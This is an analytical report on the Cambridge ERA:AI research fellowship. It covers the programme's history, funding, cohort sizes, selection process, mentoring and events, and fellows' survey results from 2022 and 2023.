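# The CERI and ERA Cambridge research fellowships: cohort reports, outcomes and lessons

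## What the fellowship is and what it is meant to achieve

The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship is a paid research programme in Cambridge, England. Roughly thirty people at a time spend eight to ten weeks there, most of them on a research project of their own about the risks of advanced AI. Nandini Shiralkar, then an engineering student at the University of Cambridge, started it in 2021 as part of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). A separate organisation, ERA, has run it since 2023. Before 2024 fellows could work on any existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. These risks, which people in the field call cause areas, included AI, pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change.

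Each fellow has a mentor and a research manager. The mentor is an outside expert who advises on the subject matter. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, mentor and fellow have a weekly call of about an hour. The research manager works for ERA, helps select the fellows, plans projects with them and checks progress each week. Fellows get a desk in a shared office in the centre of town. They finish with a talk at a symposium and a written product, which can be a policy brief, a working paper, a technical report or code with its tests.

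Fellows' pay has gone up, but the increase is smaller than it looks because they now have to find and pay for their own housing. *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (Shiralkar, writing as nandini, 2023) gives the 2023 salary as equivalent to £31,200 a year, or about £4,800 for eight weeks, plus free accommodation. The winter 2026 call, as reposted in Mansoura University's *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, gives a rate of £34,125 a year, or about £5,250 for eight weeks, again with a free room. ERA's *About the Fellowship* lists £10,000 for ten weeks in winter 2027, without housing. That raises the weekly rate from about £656 to £1,000, before Cambridge rent. ERA still pays for travel, visas and meals during working hours.

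### From CERI to ERA

CERI began in April 2021 as a university project to raise awareness of existential risk and encourage research on it. Money for the first fellowship came from a fund attached to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In *May-August 2021*, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) record a grant of $50,450 to pay ten fellows. Their reason was that, judging by similar programmes elsewhere, a summer fellowship looked like a good way for people to learn the movement's thinking and test their fit for research.

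The next summer, in 2022, CERI ran the programme for ten weeks. The usual figure of 24 fellows for that year comes only from a reader's comment under a later announcement, but it is consistent with the other numbers. Nandini put the total by the end of summer 2023 at over 60, and the ten fellows from 2021, 24 from 2022 and 31 from 2023 add up to 65.

In December 2022 the fellowship moved from CERI to ERA, at first short for Existential Risk Alliance, and CERI went back to being a student group. The stated reason was that an organisation with only one programme could focus on improving it. The change also gave the organisers an acronym less like CHERI, SERI, BERI and LERI. When one reader suggested keeping "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige, ERA replied that it wanted to be free to run a similar programme elsewhere. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, became ERA's fiscal sponsor,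 which means that ERA operated as a project within Rethink Priorities' legal and administrative structure.

The first summer under ERA still covered the full range of risks. Trinity College's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023) reports a cohort of 31 fellows. In 2024 ERA restricted the fellowship to AI, a decision that two of its former research managers publicly questioned.

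Since then fellows have worked in three tracks. Technical AI safety involves testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, studying their internals and keeping them under human control. AI governance covers laws, company policies and international agreements. Technical AI governance is technical work that supports making or enforcing rules, such as hardware that would let an inspector verify what a data centre is doing. ERA advertised all three tracks in its 2025 call, but its list of fellows for 2024 already uses them. The boundaries between tracks are loose, and in summer 2026 the technical governance track included a project on British labour policy.

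ERA does not seem to have published cohort sizes from 2024 on, so the figures for those years are counts of the names on its public lists, *Our Fellows*, *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. *Our Fellows* is undated, but ERA elsewhere labels several of the same people as 2024 fellows. The counts leave out any fellows who chose not to be listed. The summer 2026 dates come from *ERA*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at the university, and the winter 2027 dates come from Reuben (2026), *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*.

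| Cohort | Length | Fellows | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | not found | 10 (funded places) | Existential risks |
| Summer 2022 | 10 weeks, July to September | 24 (reader's comment) | Existential risks |
| Summer 2023 | 8 weeks, July to August | 31 | AI, biosecurity, nuclear, climate, miscellaneous |
| Summer 2024 | 8 weeks, 1 July to 23 August | 28 | AI only: 8 technical safety, 11 technical governance, 9 governance |
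| Summer 2025 | 8 weeks, 29 June to 24 August | 30 | AI only: 9, 9, 12 |
| Winter 2026 | 8 weeks from 2 February | 26 | AI only: 9, 10, 7 |
| Summer 2026 | 10 weeks, 6 July to 11 September | 24 | AI only: 7, 8, 9 |
| Winter 2027 | 10 weeks, 18 January to 26 March | 30 to 35 planned | AI only, same three tracks |

The completed cohorts total 173 people. ERA cites more than 200 researchers, presumably because it also counts people from its newer programmes. One of these is a separate fellowship on biological risks that AI makes worse, which brought biosecurity back after the main fellowship dropped it in 2024. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* described an eight-week programme run with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. The summer 2026 round was to last ten weeks from 6 July, according to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub*. ERA also offers some of its strongest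 fellows funded positions of six months or more to continue their research.

The intake has changed along with the subject. More than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates, and in the 2024 call the organisers still expected mainly students and people early in their careers. The 2025 cohort included a former US diplomat and a data analytics manager with 13 years at Meta, and the winter 2027 call is open to researchers at any career stage. Comparing what the 2022 and 2025 fellows did next would therefore mean comparing rather different groups.

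### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has been the main known funder since 2022. Its first grant was $509,543 for CERI's summer programme, according to *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving.

The next two grants each have two published values. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* lists the first at £661,720, and Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2023) dates it to January 2023. Open Philanthropy had listed this grant at £815,760 before revising the figure in April 2025. Its *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* lists the second grant, for the AI fellowship, at £809,000, while Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance* lists it at £611,738. The Longterm Wiki page is a copy of the funder's database entry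 and also mentions an update in April 2025, so the lower figure is probably the current one, though only the copy supports it. The funder gives no reason for either cut. ERA may have returned unspent money, but that is a guess.

Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2024) dates the AI grant to January 2024, while Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* refers to support in April 2024. Either these are two dates for the same grant or there was a second grant in April. The 2025 award is by far the largest, at £1,876,458, and covers two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance.

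None of this gives a cost per fellow. Only the small 2021 grant has a stated number of fellows, and it was for paying them, so it excludes any spending on organisers, the office and housing.

### The 2023 theory of change

ERA published a theory of change for the 2023 fellowship, which is a chain of steps that should lead from the programme's activities to its intended effect. In the first steps, ERA finds promising people early in their careers, trains them, introduces them to experts and supports them while they try out research as a job. Some then take up work on existential risk that they would otherwise have passed over, or stay in it when they would otherwise have left. This gives the field more and better researchers, which should reduce the risk.

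The middle step is a claim about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. A fellow who would have become an AI safety researcher anyway adds little on this measure, unless the summer made them a noticeably better one.

ERA set four objectives for the fellowship. Fellows should understand existential risk better, gain the knowledge and skills to study it, find out whether a career in it suits them, and build connections with other researchers. The research project is the centre of the programme and serves the first two objectives, as do the seminars and reading groups. Sessions on writing, forecasting and drawing up a theory of change also build knowledge and skills. Networking events and group projects build connections, and ERA says they also help fellows find out whether the career suits them, because meeting working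 researchers gives them a clearer idea of the job. ERA does not formally credit the research project with this third objective, although it assumes elsewhere that people learn whether research suits them by doing it.

ERA listed eight assumptions and said how confident it was in each:

| Assumption | ERA's confidence | ERA's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| There is demand for such a fellowship | High | Talks with funders and other organisers; more than 600 applicants |
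| ERA has the money, staff and facilities | High | Earlier fundraising; third round of the programme |
| Fellows are open to learning | High | At least 81% named learning as a top priority before the start |
| Networking leads to collaboration | High | Past fellows valued networking most; academic studies |
| Projects suit the fellows and represent the field | Medium | Individual matching, though mentors have more sway over the research |
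| Hands-on work helps people judge their fit | Medium | Past fellows valued it; studies of internships, not all favourable |
| Established researchers and policymakers will engage | Medium | Past networking; range of speakers |
| Fellows stay in existential risk research | Low | Personal contact and rough web searches |

ERA was most confident about what it could observe before or during the summer and least confident about the last item, on which the rest of the chain depends. It deserves credit for this, and its confidence was about right given what it knew, though some of the "high" ratings look generous. Fellows' enjoyment of meeting people is weak evidence that they went on to work together, so that claim rests mainly on the academic studies ERA cites. The 600 applications show that people want a paid summer in Cambridge, but not that the field is short of junior researchers, for which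 ERA relied on conversations with funders and fellow organisers.

It also named five ways the programme could fail. It rated three as moderate risks: that the programme itself puts fellows off the field, that they make few useful contacts (remote fellows especially), and that they produce little research. It rated poor skill development and low satisfaction as low risks, and added that a programme can also go wrong by chasing good survey scores. None of the five has a public threshold, though ERA said that it tracked a more rigorous set of targets internally.

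The hardest problem is telling whether the programme has worked. Because testing fit was one of its objectives, it succeeds if a fellow goes into existential risk research, but also if a fellow finds the work a bad fit and moves to something else useful. ERA raised this problem itself, asking readers how it could tell real success from a habit of explaining every outcome as a good one, and had no answer at the time. One answer would be to set in advance how many fellows should stay in the field, and to compare fellows with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place.

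This helps explain why ERA gives fellows so much freedom with their projects. ERA wanted people who could later set their own research agendas, and it thought they would learn this by proposing a question, running into its limits and revising it. Someone who carries out a senior researcher's plan may well produce a better paper in eight weeks, but would get less of this practice. ERA would not count training and infrastructure alone as success. Shiralkar told Trinity College that the programme was more "a hub for building a community" than a route to publication, but insisted that research should change something outside the journals. Output still matters on this view, as the list of failures shows, but it matters less than what fellows can do afterwards, which takes years to observe.

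### Which cohorts have public reports

Detailed public accounts exist for two summers, 2022 and 2023. *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* (Aldred, 2022) collects the closing talks from the first, and CERI's fellows that year took part in a survey shared with programmes at Stanford and in Switzerland. For 2023, ERA wrote a series of posts on its theory of change, selection of fellows, events and culture, and the careers of its alumni.

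Nandini's July 2023 plan for that series included an impact evaluation, to be published by the end of September. In the last post, ERA wrote that it was evaluating its impact in-house and "might" publish the result. No published version has turned up.

No cohort report is available for 2021 or for any cohort from 2024 onwards. For the later years, ERA has published lists of fellows, a selection of their papers and *Alumni outcomes*, which has twelve testimonials and the current employers of alumni whom ERA chose to feature. The two summers with detailed accounts cover about 55 of the 173 fellows, all from before the programme narrowed to AI.

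## How fellows are chosen and supported

Only the summer 2023 selection round has a full public account. Oscar Delaney, who worked at ERA as a research manager, describes the round from the application form to the final offers in *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023) and is frank about what went wrong.

### The 2023 round

ERA kept applications open for 22 days and received 631 from 556 people, since one person could apply in several cause areas. There were 167 applications for AI governance, 127 for technical AI safety, 100 for climate, 96 for biosecurity, 86 for miscellaneous projects and 51 for nuclear risk. These add up to 627, and OscarD does not explain the other four. Nearly half the applications were for the two AI tracks, a year before ERA dropped the other subjects.

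Applicants sent a CV, to which ERA gave very little weight, and answered open-ended questions about their motivation, reasoning, experience and chosen subject. ERA then invited 80 of them to an interview of about 30 minutes with the research manager for their cause area. Every candidate in an area got the same questions. ERA accepted 31 people, or 39% of interviewees and 5% of applications. It had planned for about 20, but it liked so many candidates that it added remote places for people it could not host in Cambridge.

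Within each cause area, ERA ranked candidates roughly by a weighted average, with the application (A) and the interview (I) in a ratio of 5:3:

$$S = \frac{5A + 3I}{8}$$

ERA has not published its marking scale, so this example assumes both parts are marked out of ten. A candidate who scores 8 for the application and 6 for the interview gets 7.25 overall, while one who scores 7 and 9 gets 7.75. A candidate who is one point behind on the application must score more than 1.67 points higher in the interview to rank ahead.

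The interview probably mattered more than the 5:3 weighting of application to interview suggests. Only people with good applications were interviewed, so their application scores would have been close. For example, if their application scores ran from 7 to 9 and their interview scores from 3 to 9, the application could move the final score by at most 1.25 points and the interview by 2.25. This would fit OscarD's remark that the interviews changed the ranking considerably.

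ERA could not compare scores across cause areas, so it used its judgement to decide how many places each area got. The cohort had 16 men, 13 women and two people who were non-binary or did not specify. Ten fellows came from the US and nine from the UK, with no more than two from any other country. ERA thought a wider spread of countries might be good for the field but was unsure how to achieve it.

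### Whether the interview was needed

Interviewees' application and interview scores were positively correlated, but not very strongly. OscarD took this as a reason to keep the interview, because if the scores had agreed closely, ERA could have chosen people from their application forms alone. But Joseph Lemien pointed out in a comment on the post that ERA had interviewed only people with high application scores. A correlation looks weaker when everyone in the sample is similar on one of the two measures, which is called range restriction. For instance, height is a big advantage in basketball, but it is a poor guide to who plays best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

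The effect can be large. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated two test scores with a correlation of 0.50. When they kept only the people in the top half on one test, the correlation fell to 0.33. ERA interviewed about the top 13%, and by the standard formula a cut that severe would lower the same 0.50 to roughly 0.24. The correlation could therefore be weak among ERA's interviewees but moderate among all applicants. ERA did not publish a figure for its own correlation, so outsiders cannot correct it.

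Lemien's suggestion that ERA might reasonably do without interviews seems too strong. Even a true correlation of 0.50 between application and interview scores would leave three-quarters of the variation in interview scores unexplained by the application, and some of that is probably useful information. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in ordinary hiring, structured interviews have an average correlation of 0.42 with job performance, the highest of any method compared, against 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Results varied a lot between settings, and the paper could not establish whether structured interviews work equally well for inexperienced candidates, who were most of ERA's target group. ERA could settle the question for itself by checking which score better predicted how fellows' research turned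 out, but it has not published such a check. Delaney replied to Lemien that this literature was new to him and that the point made sense.

### The long form

ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form. The 17 fellows who answered a later survey had spent an average of 6.8 hours, ranging from one to 20. OscarD called the two-hour request unrealistic and a mistake. If all 631 applications averaged 6.8 hours, they took about 4,300 hours in total, or nearly 140 hours for each of the 31 places, compared with 41 hours per place at two hours per application.

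The 140-hour figure is probably too high, because all 17 respondents had been accepted. People who spend a weekend on the application presumably write better answers and are more likely to get in. Those who applied in two areas could also reuse their answers to the shared questions. But successful applicants may know the field better and so work faster than beginners. With so few responses and such a wide spread, the average could easily be off by two or three hours.

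People had already argued about the length of the form after the 2022 round. A reader called Rina, commenting on ERA's December 2022 announcement, remembered that year's application as very long and pointed out that 650 people had applied for 24 places. Rina proposed a shorter first filter, which would save 87 hours in total even if it only cut the time from an hour to 20 minutes for the weakest fifth of applicants. Rina also knew people who had spent more than five hours on applications to similar fellowships and were frustrated to get no feedback.

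Moritz von Knebel, a successful applicant that year who later became a research manager at ERA, disagreed. To write the proposal, von Knebel spent hours reading published research agendas to check that the idea filled a real gap. Von Knebel said this would have been worthwhile even after a rejection, but admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. Shiralkar said the organisers had chosen a long application form partly because applicants could learn from completing it, and that several had told the organisers they did.

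Rina has the stronger argument. The benefit is real for someone with a half-formed research idea, but the evidence for it comes from a successful applicant and the organisers, while at least 95% of applications failed. A short first stage would reserve the long form for people with a decent chance. If everyone in 2023 had filled in a 20-minute form and only the best 200 had gone on to the full one, applicants would have spent about 1,570 hours in total instead of 4,300. But ERA would have rejected more than 400 applications based on 20 minutes of writing each.

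Nine of the 17 fellows thought the application form was slightly too long, and eight thought it was about right. OscarD wanted to shorten it only slightly, since most of the questions had been useful for choosing people, but said ERA might add a second stage.

### Other mistakes, and the process since

ERA had also been vague about how senior applicants should be. Some were under 18, which would have made hiring them legally difficult, and ERA considered several others overqualified. OscarD was not sure stricter wording would help, because people judge their own level so differently, and thought it might be best to let everyone apply and sort them afterwards.

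The most useful of the proposed fixes was to mark applications question by question. In 2023 a marker read one person's whole application before going on to the next. OscarD wanted one person to mark the first question for all applicants, a second person to mark the second question, and so on. Every applicant would then have the same marker for a given question, and a strong first answer could not raise the mark for a weak second one. OscarD thought markers would have to wait until the deadline to start. Jamie Harris, who ran a programme with 750 applicants, replied that they could mark each question in batches as applications came in, though the marking would be a little less consistent.

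ERA's application form let people exceed the word limit, which left markers to invent penalties. Its rejection email contained so many helpful links that some applicants' spam filters caught it, and those applicants thought ERA had never replied. OscarD also wanted interviewers to practise on a colleague, and the whole round to start earlier to leave more time for visas and for people with competing offers. But ERA moved fast, sending offers 16 days after the deadline, and it gave feedback to 19 of the 23 people who asked.

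The programme deliberately did not ask applicants what they would do if rejected. Favouring people with poor alternatives might increase its counterfactual impact, but would also give applicants a reason to make their alternatives sound worse.

ERA has since changed some of this. It now states the minimum age and, for winter 2027, closed applications 18 weeks before the start. According to ERA, about the top 20% of applicants get a first interview, and the most promising then have a shorter second one while ERA contacts their references. It again says the form should take about two hours. In the winter 2027 call, Reuben promised that ERA would review applications as they arrived and make offers as soon as it found suitable people. To mark by question, ERA would therefore have to work in batches, as Harris suggested. It has not said whether it marks that way.

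Competition seems to have become much fiercer. An applicant who was rejected at the recorded video interview stage commented under *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Winter 2026 Fellowship* that they had heard of more than 3,000 applications for 30 places. If this hearsay is right, about 1% got in. Even if the form took only two hours, applicants would have spent 200 hours on it per place, more than in 2023.

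### Mentors and research managers

In 2023 fellows arrived with a research proposal but usually no mentor. The research manager helped them refine the proposal, work out who might use the results and find a suitable expert to mentor them. During the summer the mentor commented on the research output, while the research manager dealt with obstacles and stepped in when fellow and mentor were not communicating well. A research manager at MATS, another AI safety research programme, describes a similar arrangement there in *About my Job*.

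ERA required a research abstract at the end of the first week, a presentation in week five and the final product in week eight. Each fellow met weekly with their manager to review the past week's tasks and agree on the next ones, which helped to catch bad plans early. A typical bad plan relied on a software library to provide an implementation that did not exist.

ERA published the managers' own estimates of how long all this took:

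| Task | Time per fellow |
|---|---|
| Weekly meeting | 1 hour a week, plus 30 minutes' preparation |
| Comments on text, emails and code | 0 to 30 minutes a week, plus 1 to 2 hours after the programme |
| Discussing ideas, careers and existential risk | 0 to 60 minutes a week |
| Chance conversations | 0 to 60 minutes a week |
| Messages on Slack, the office chat system | 0 to 30 minutes a week |
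| Clarifying the purpose of the project | 1 to 3 hours of meetings and 1 to 2 hours of reading, mostly before the start |

The weekly items total 1.5 to 4.5 hours per fellow. With 31 fellows in six cause areas, a manager would have had about five fellows, or 7.5 to 22.5 hours of work a week before any work on events. Most of the variation comes from informal contact, which took noticeably more time than ERA had expected. Some fellows wanted their managers to ask about the project over coffee. ERA assumed that others would find this stressful, so managers did it only when it came naturally or the fellow brought it up.

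A majority of fellows answered an anonymous survey after the programme. ERA warned that more critical fellows may not have replied, and it reported most of the comments without saying how many people made them. Fellows liked having a manager who was available, answered quickly, read drafts and questioned their plans. They also valued introductions to other researchers and news of jobs. For some, the best part of having a manager was talking informally about their field and existential risk. Managers also reassured fellows who doubted that they belonged in the programme.

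Some fellows complained that the managers were too junior. ERA replied that more senior people might not have wanted the job. That is plausible, though ERA had first advertised the role as "Cause Area Lead", which may have attracted different people. ERA also suggested that the managers' inexperience was linked to some lack of professionalism, such as urgent last-minute messages and having no standard way to approach possible mentors. This link is a guess, and better planning could have fixed both problems without more senior managers.

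Fellows also wanted to see the schedule before they arrived and to know what ERA would expect of them at each stage. Some would have liked more reminders of the ambitious goals they had started with, while others were glad their manager left them alone. One fellow and their manager disagreed about how ambitious the project should be. Another fellow felt that their manager was not very invested in the project, apparently because the two had different worldviews. ERA says neither case did much harm.

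How much a manager needs to know about the subject depends on how much time the mentor has. Most fellows found it much more useful to discuss the substance of their research with their mentor than with their manager, but an expert manager was helpful when the mentor had little time. ERA has since moved towards managers who can also do some mentoring. Its job advert, *AI Research Managers*, lists direct mentoring as a possible duty.

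ERA now lists seven managers for the AI fellowship, including a cybersecurity PhD who founded a startup, a former astrophysicist and someone who worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Two others are former fellows, and one winter 2026 manager had been a fellow only the summer before. The team looks more experienced than the 2023 complaints suggest, but there is no published survey of recent fellows' views of it.

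### The 2023 events

ERA opened the 2023 programme with two days of introductory talks, mostly by researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The talks covered the field's main concepts, history and ethics, how to study possible futures and how to do a literature review. Fellows new to existential risk benefited most, and a few people changed their research question afterwards. Some who already knew the field found the talks less useful.

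Over the eight weeks, ERA counted 34 speaker events, including the introduction and a day trip to Oxford. Fellows could question someone from Google DeepMind, learn forecasting or hear Rose Gottemoeller, formerly of NATO, speak about negotiation. An outside facilitator led a general discussion group on existential risk, and other groups covered AI, nuclear risk and biological risk. Most events drew people from several cause areas. ERA also paid for dinner when fellows met to discuss papers, which led to two groups run by fellows.

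The organisers invited speakers who disagreed with one another, including critics of effective altruism, and told fellows that ERA had no official position on most questions. They thought this made people more willing to disagree, but said that the mix of fellows and managers may have mattered just as much.

The most common complaint about organisation was that events appeared in the calendar at short notice. One fellow rated the events 9 for quality and 2 for organisation. ERA noted that late planning had given speakers more flexibility.

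Training in research methods was a more serious weakness, and ERA concluded that its attempts to provide it had been rather unsuccessful. Someone working on the mathematics of AI agents and someone studying treaties need very different skills, so a talk for the whole group will not teach either of them much. The events generally helped broad projects more than narrow ones. The obvious remedies are to teach methods in small groups or leave them to mentors, but ERA did not settle on one.

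Networking also fell short. ERA had planned to move from basic skills towards meetings with outside researchers as the summer went on, but this mostly did not happen, partly because many researchers are away in August and partly because fellows wanted the time for their projects. Few outsiders came to the closing symposium. Less formal contact worked better. Fellows visited other organisations, mentors and managers made introductions, and one speaker who invited people to get in touch had several calls with fellows.

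ERA also regretted not sharing its events more widely. Participants from other programmes joined some sessions, which didn't seem to lower the quality. Many of the talks were online, so admitting more people would have required almost no extra resources.

By 2025 the programme offered more of the training and outside events that had been missing. ERA lists over 30 speakers and 15 workshops for that year, and its outside events have included a policy event at the House of Lords, a two-day conference in London, and a networking event with a centre at RAND, an American research institute. These should give fellows more contact with outsiders, but the number of workshops does not show whether fellows learned the methods they needed.

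### Advice that supervisors kept repeating

At the end of summer 2022, one of CERI's leaders wrote down typical feedback to fellows. A supervisor of the 2024 AI fellows did the same after the first week, having talked to about six of them. Both strongly emphasized knowing who the research is for. The supervisor described a common failure in which someone picks an interesting topic, works on it for months and writes up to 50 pages, then finds that nobody in particular needs them.

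Fellows were advised to identify their intended readers early. In 2022, one fellow who was writing for a particular grantmaker was advised to contact that grantmaker straight away and ask which conclusions would help with a decision. Another wanted to reduce hostility between two parties. The supervisor asked what would have to happen just before relations improved, who would have to do it, and how the research would reach those people.

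Most projects in 2022 were meant to end in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum or a document for a decision-maker in that movement. The 2024 supervisor was thinking more of government officials as readers, who are unlikely to come across a long paper by chance, and suggested sending them short memos or draft legislation directly.

Both allowed an exception for people who mainly want to learn. This is reasonable in a training programme but lenient, because almost any project without a reader can count as training.

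Supervisors also warned fellows against taking on too much. The 2022 supervisor advised them to keep the question narrow, state a conclusion even when unsure of it, and put a number on words like "likely". In that supervisor's experience, junior researchers more often start writing too late than too early, and much of what they read in the meantime is irrelevant. Writing early shows them which gaps they need to fill. The 2024 supervisor suggested that undecided fellows spend two weeks looking briefly at several topics and the other six on the best one.

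At the start of a project, the 2024 supervisor usually sent a one- or two-page outline to about ten people who could comment on it or pass it on. Most fellows do not yet know ten such people, so they depend on their mentor and research manager for introductions.

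## What fellows reported in surveys

In summer 2022, CERI and two similar fellowships, SERI at Stanford and CHERI in Switzerland, gave their participants the same questionnaires. This joint survey is the most detailed public record of what CERI's fellows thought of their summer, although most of the published results pool all three programmes.

### Who answered the 2022 survey

The organisers sent out questionnaires at the start, middle and end. Of the 78 participants, 68 answered at least one, 50 answered the last and 20 answered all three.

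| | CERI | SERI | CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 33 | 21 |
| Applications | about 650 | about 325 | about 80 |
| Share accepted | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Length | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Setting | Shared housing and office in Cambridge | 12 in person, 21 remote | At least a week and a weekend together |
| Pay | £5,600 | $7,500 | 6,000 Swiss francs |

To protect anonymity, the organisers had each fellow make up an identifier from personal details, or pick a random number and keep it. Two pairs of fellows ended up with the same identifier, so the organisers lost four sets of answers. Others skipped a questionnaire or could not reproduce their identifier. The organisers could match only 25 of the 50 final questionnaires with one from the start. If those 25 people were spread across the programmes in proportion to programme size, about eight were from CERI.

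Fellows gave their programme, cause area and gender only in the last questionnaire, so anyone who didn't complete it is missing from the CERI results altogether. Unhappy fellows may have been less likely to complete it.

The survey's author had been involved with CERI since September 2021 and had helped design its application process, but did not run the fellowship day to day. The author disclosed this involvement and published several unflattering results, so deliberate spin seems unlikely. The involvement is a bigger concern for the free-text answers, which the author categorized alone.

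### Career plans that did not change

Fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average across the programmes was around 0.8 at the start and did not measurably rise.

The author suggested this could be a ceiling effect, meaning the answers started so close to the maximum that they had little room to rise. A fellow at 0.8 can rise by at most 0.2 but can fall by 0.8. If ten fellows start at 0.8, and nine rise to 0.85 while the tenth falls to 0.35, the average stays at 0.8 even though the summer made nearly everyone a little more committed.

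The ceiling probably explains only part of the result. CHERI's fellows started about one standard deviation lower, so they had more room to rise. Their answers changed more, but in both directions. The largest increase was at CHERI, and so were four large drops. However, about two-thirds of fellows in a similar programme at the University of Chicago were new to the subject, and its organiser reported that these newcomers came to see existential risk as far more important. That programme used its own questionnaire, and the organiser gave no figures.

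This makes it hard for programmes to decide whom to admit. CHERI deliberately took some people who knew little about existential risk, because they were less likely to find a similar opportunity elsewhere. CERI had far more applicants per place and may have favoured those who were already committed. Committed applicants are more likely to stay in the field, but a summer in Cambridge can do little to influence their decision to enter it.

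When asked what they would have done without a place, fellows most often mentioned an unrelated internship, research or study on their own, nothing related to their career, or a job elsewhere in the effective altruism movement. Without the programme, many would therefore have done much less supervised research that summer. The organisers asked about specific career plans at the start but did not repeat the question at the end, so the survey cannot show whether fellows changed which job they were aiming for.

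### Learning research without feeling readier for it

Fellows also rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be doing a research project of at least a year, with a mentor but with many of the ideas being their own. The average barely changed over the summer. Yet fellows named learning to do research as one of the most valuable parts of the programme, along with networking and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs. On average, they rated their gain in research skills 5.7 out of 10, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. A reader of the results asked how fellows could learn to do research without feeling more comfortable doing it.

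The survey questions explain part of the puzzle. Fellows could tick as many benefits as they liked, and each person's vote was split equally among them. This ranks the benefits but doesn't measure their size, so learning research could come near the top even if nobody learned much. The 5.7 is also only just above 5.5, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10. And most CERI fellows that year were undergraduates, many of whom had probably never done the academic internship they were comparing the fellowship with.

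The average stayed flat even though many fellows became slightly more comfortable with research, because a few became much less comfortable. For example, the average doesn't change if eight people go up by half a point and two go down by two points.

One possible explanation is that fellows were already comfortable with research, and many did start with high scores. They were less comfortable with entrepreneurial projects, such as founding a charity, and there the average rose more in all three programmes, which would fit with research scores having less room to grow. But the same pattern would appear if young people simply became more confident about everything over a summer, as the author tentatively concluded, and neither explanation accounts for the large drops.

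The drops make more sense if some fellows discovered how hard research is. Questionnaire designers use the term "response shift" for when people improve but judge themselves by a stricter standard because they have also learned what good work looks like. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies I* notes that people may be more confident in their knowledge before a class than after it, because the class shows them how much there is to know.

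*Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* describes the then-test, a common way to measure response shift. At the end of a programme, people rate themselves as they are now and then as they were at the start, using the same standards for both. The response shift is the difference between this look-back rating and the rating they gave at the start.

The shift in fellows' standards may well be small. In *Assessment of two different types of bias*, medical students' look-back ratings were lower than their original ones, but the effect size was under 0.2, and using them changed the estimated learning gain by only 3.3% on average. A shift of that size among fellows would not hide much progress. But fellows who have never run a long research project may have a vaguer idea of what one involves than medical students have of their course, so their standards could change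 more.

Fellows may also have overstated what they learned. *Communication skills training and the conceptual structure of empathy among medical students* describes a "good subject effect", in which people assume that training must have taught them something. Anonymity removes most of the reason to please the organisers, but people still like to think they spent their summer well. In *Mentor and Undergraduate Student Comparisons of Students' Research Skills*, undergraduates rated their own research skills higher than their faculty mentors did. Still, CERI, SERI and CHERI fellows rated their skill gain at 5.7 and their enjoyment at 8 or 9, so they probably did not inflate their skill gain greatly.

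The most likely account is a fairly dull one. Most fellows arrived confident and learned about as much as they would have in a decent internship, and a few got a shock. But the survey cannot rule out that they learned much less than they thought. The three explanations do make different predictions:

| Explanation | Fellows who start less comfortable | Look-back rating of their starting level | Work marked blind, before and after |
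|---|---|---|---|
| High starting point | Become more comfortable | About the same as the original | Improves |
| More realistic view | May become even less comfortable | Lower than the original | Improves |
| Flattering self-report | No clear change | Lower than the original | Does not improve |

A then-test, in which fellows rate their starting ability at the end of the programme, could not by itself show whether they had become more realistic about that ability or were overstating their progress, because someone convinced they learned a lot will also rate their earlier self lower. Marked work could help distinguish the two. Fellows could write a short research proposal on an unfamiliar question in the first week and another in the last, to be marked by people who don't know which came first. Half the fellows would get the questions in reverse order, in case one is easier. Applicants who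 narrowly missed a place could do the same exercise, to show how much people improve over a summer without the fellowship.

Mentors' opinions are not a reliable substitute for independent assessment of fellows' work, although they would be easier to collect. *Faculty mentors', graduate students', and performance-based assessments of students' research skill development* (Feldon, Maher and colleagues, 2014) compared the views of science students and their mentors with independent ratings of the students' written proposals. In most cases, student and mentor did not identify the same strengths and weaknesses.

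### Contacts, and whether being in person matters

Networking was also near the top of the list of benefits. Fully remote fellows finished with about four other participants they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, such as an introduction or comments on a draft, compared with about ten for fellows who attended partly or fully in person. Remote fellows expected to stay in touch with two people, while the others expected to stay in touch with five. Remote fellows also felt much less part of the group. The author concluded that being together for part of the programme provides most of the benefit of being together throughout.

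That conclusion is less certain than it looks from the numbers. Nearly all the CERI respondents were fully in person and nearly all the CHERI respondents were partly in person, so the fully remote group came almost entirely from SERI. The comparison between settings is therefore largely a comparison between three programmes, which also differed in length, selection and how they matched fellows with mentors. The CERI fellows shared housing as well as an office. Some fellows may also have known people in the field before they arrived, and the survey could not separate those contacts from new ones.

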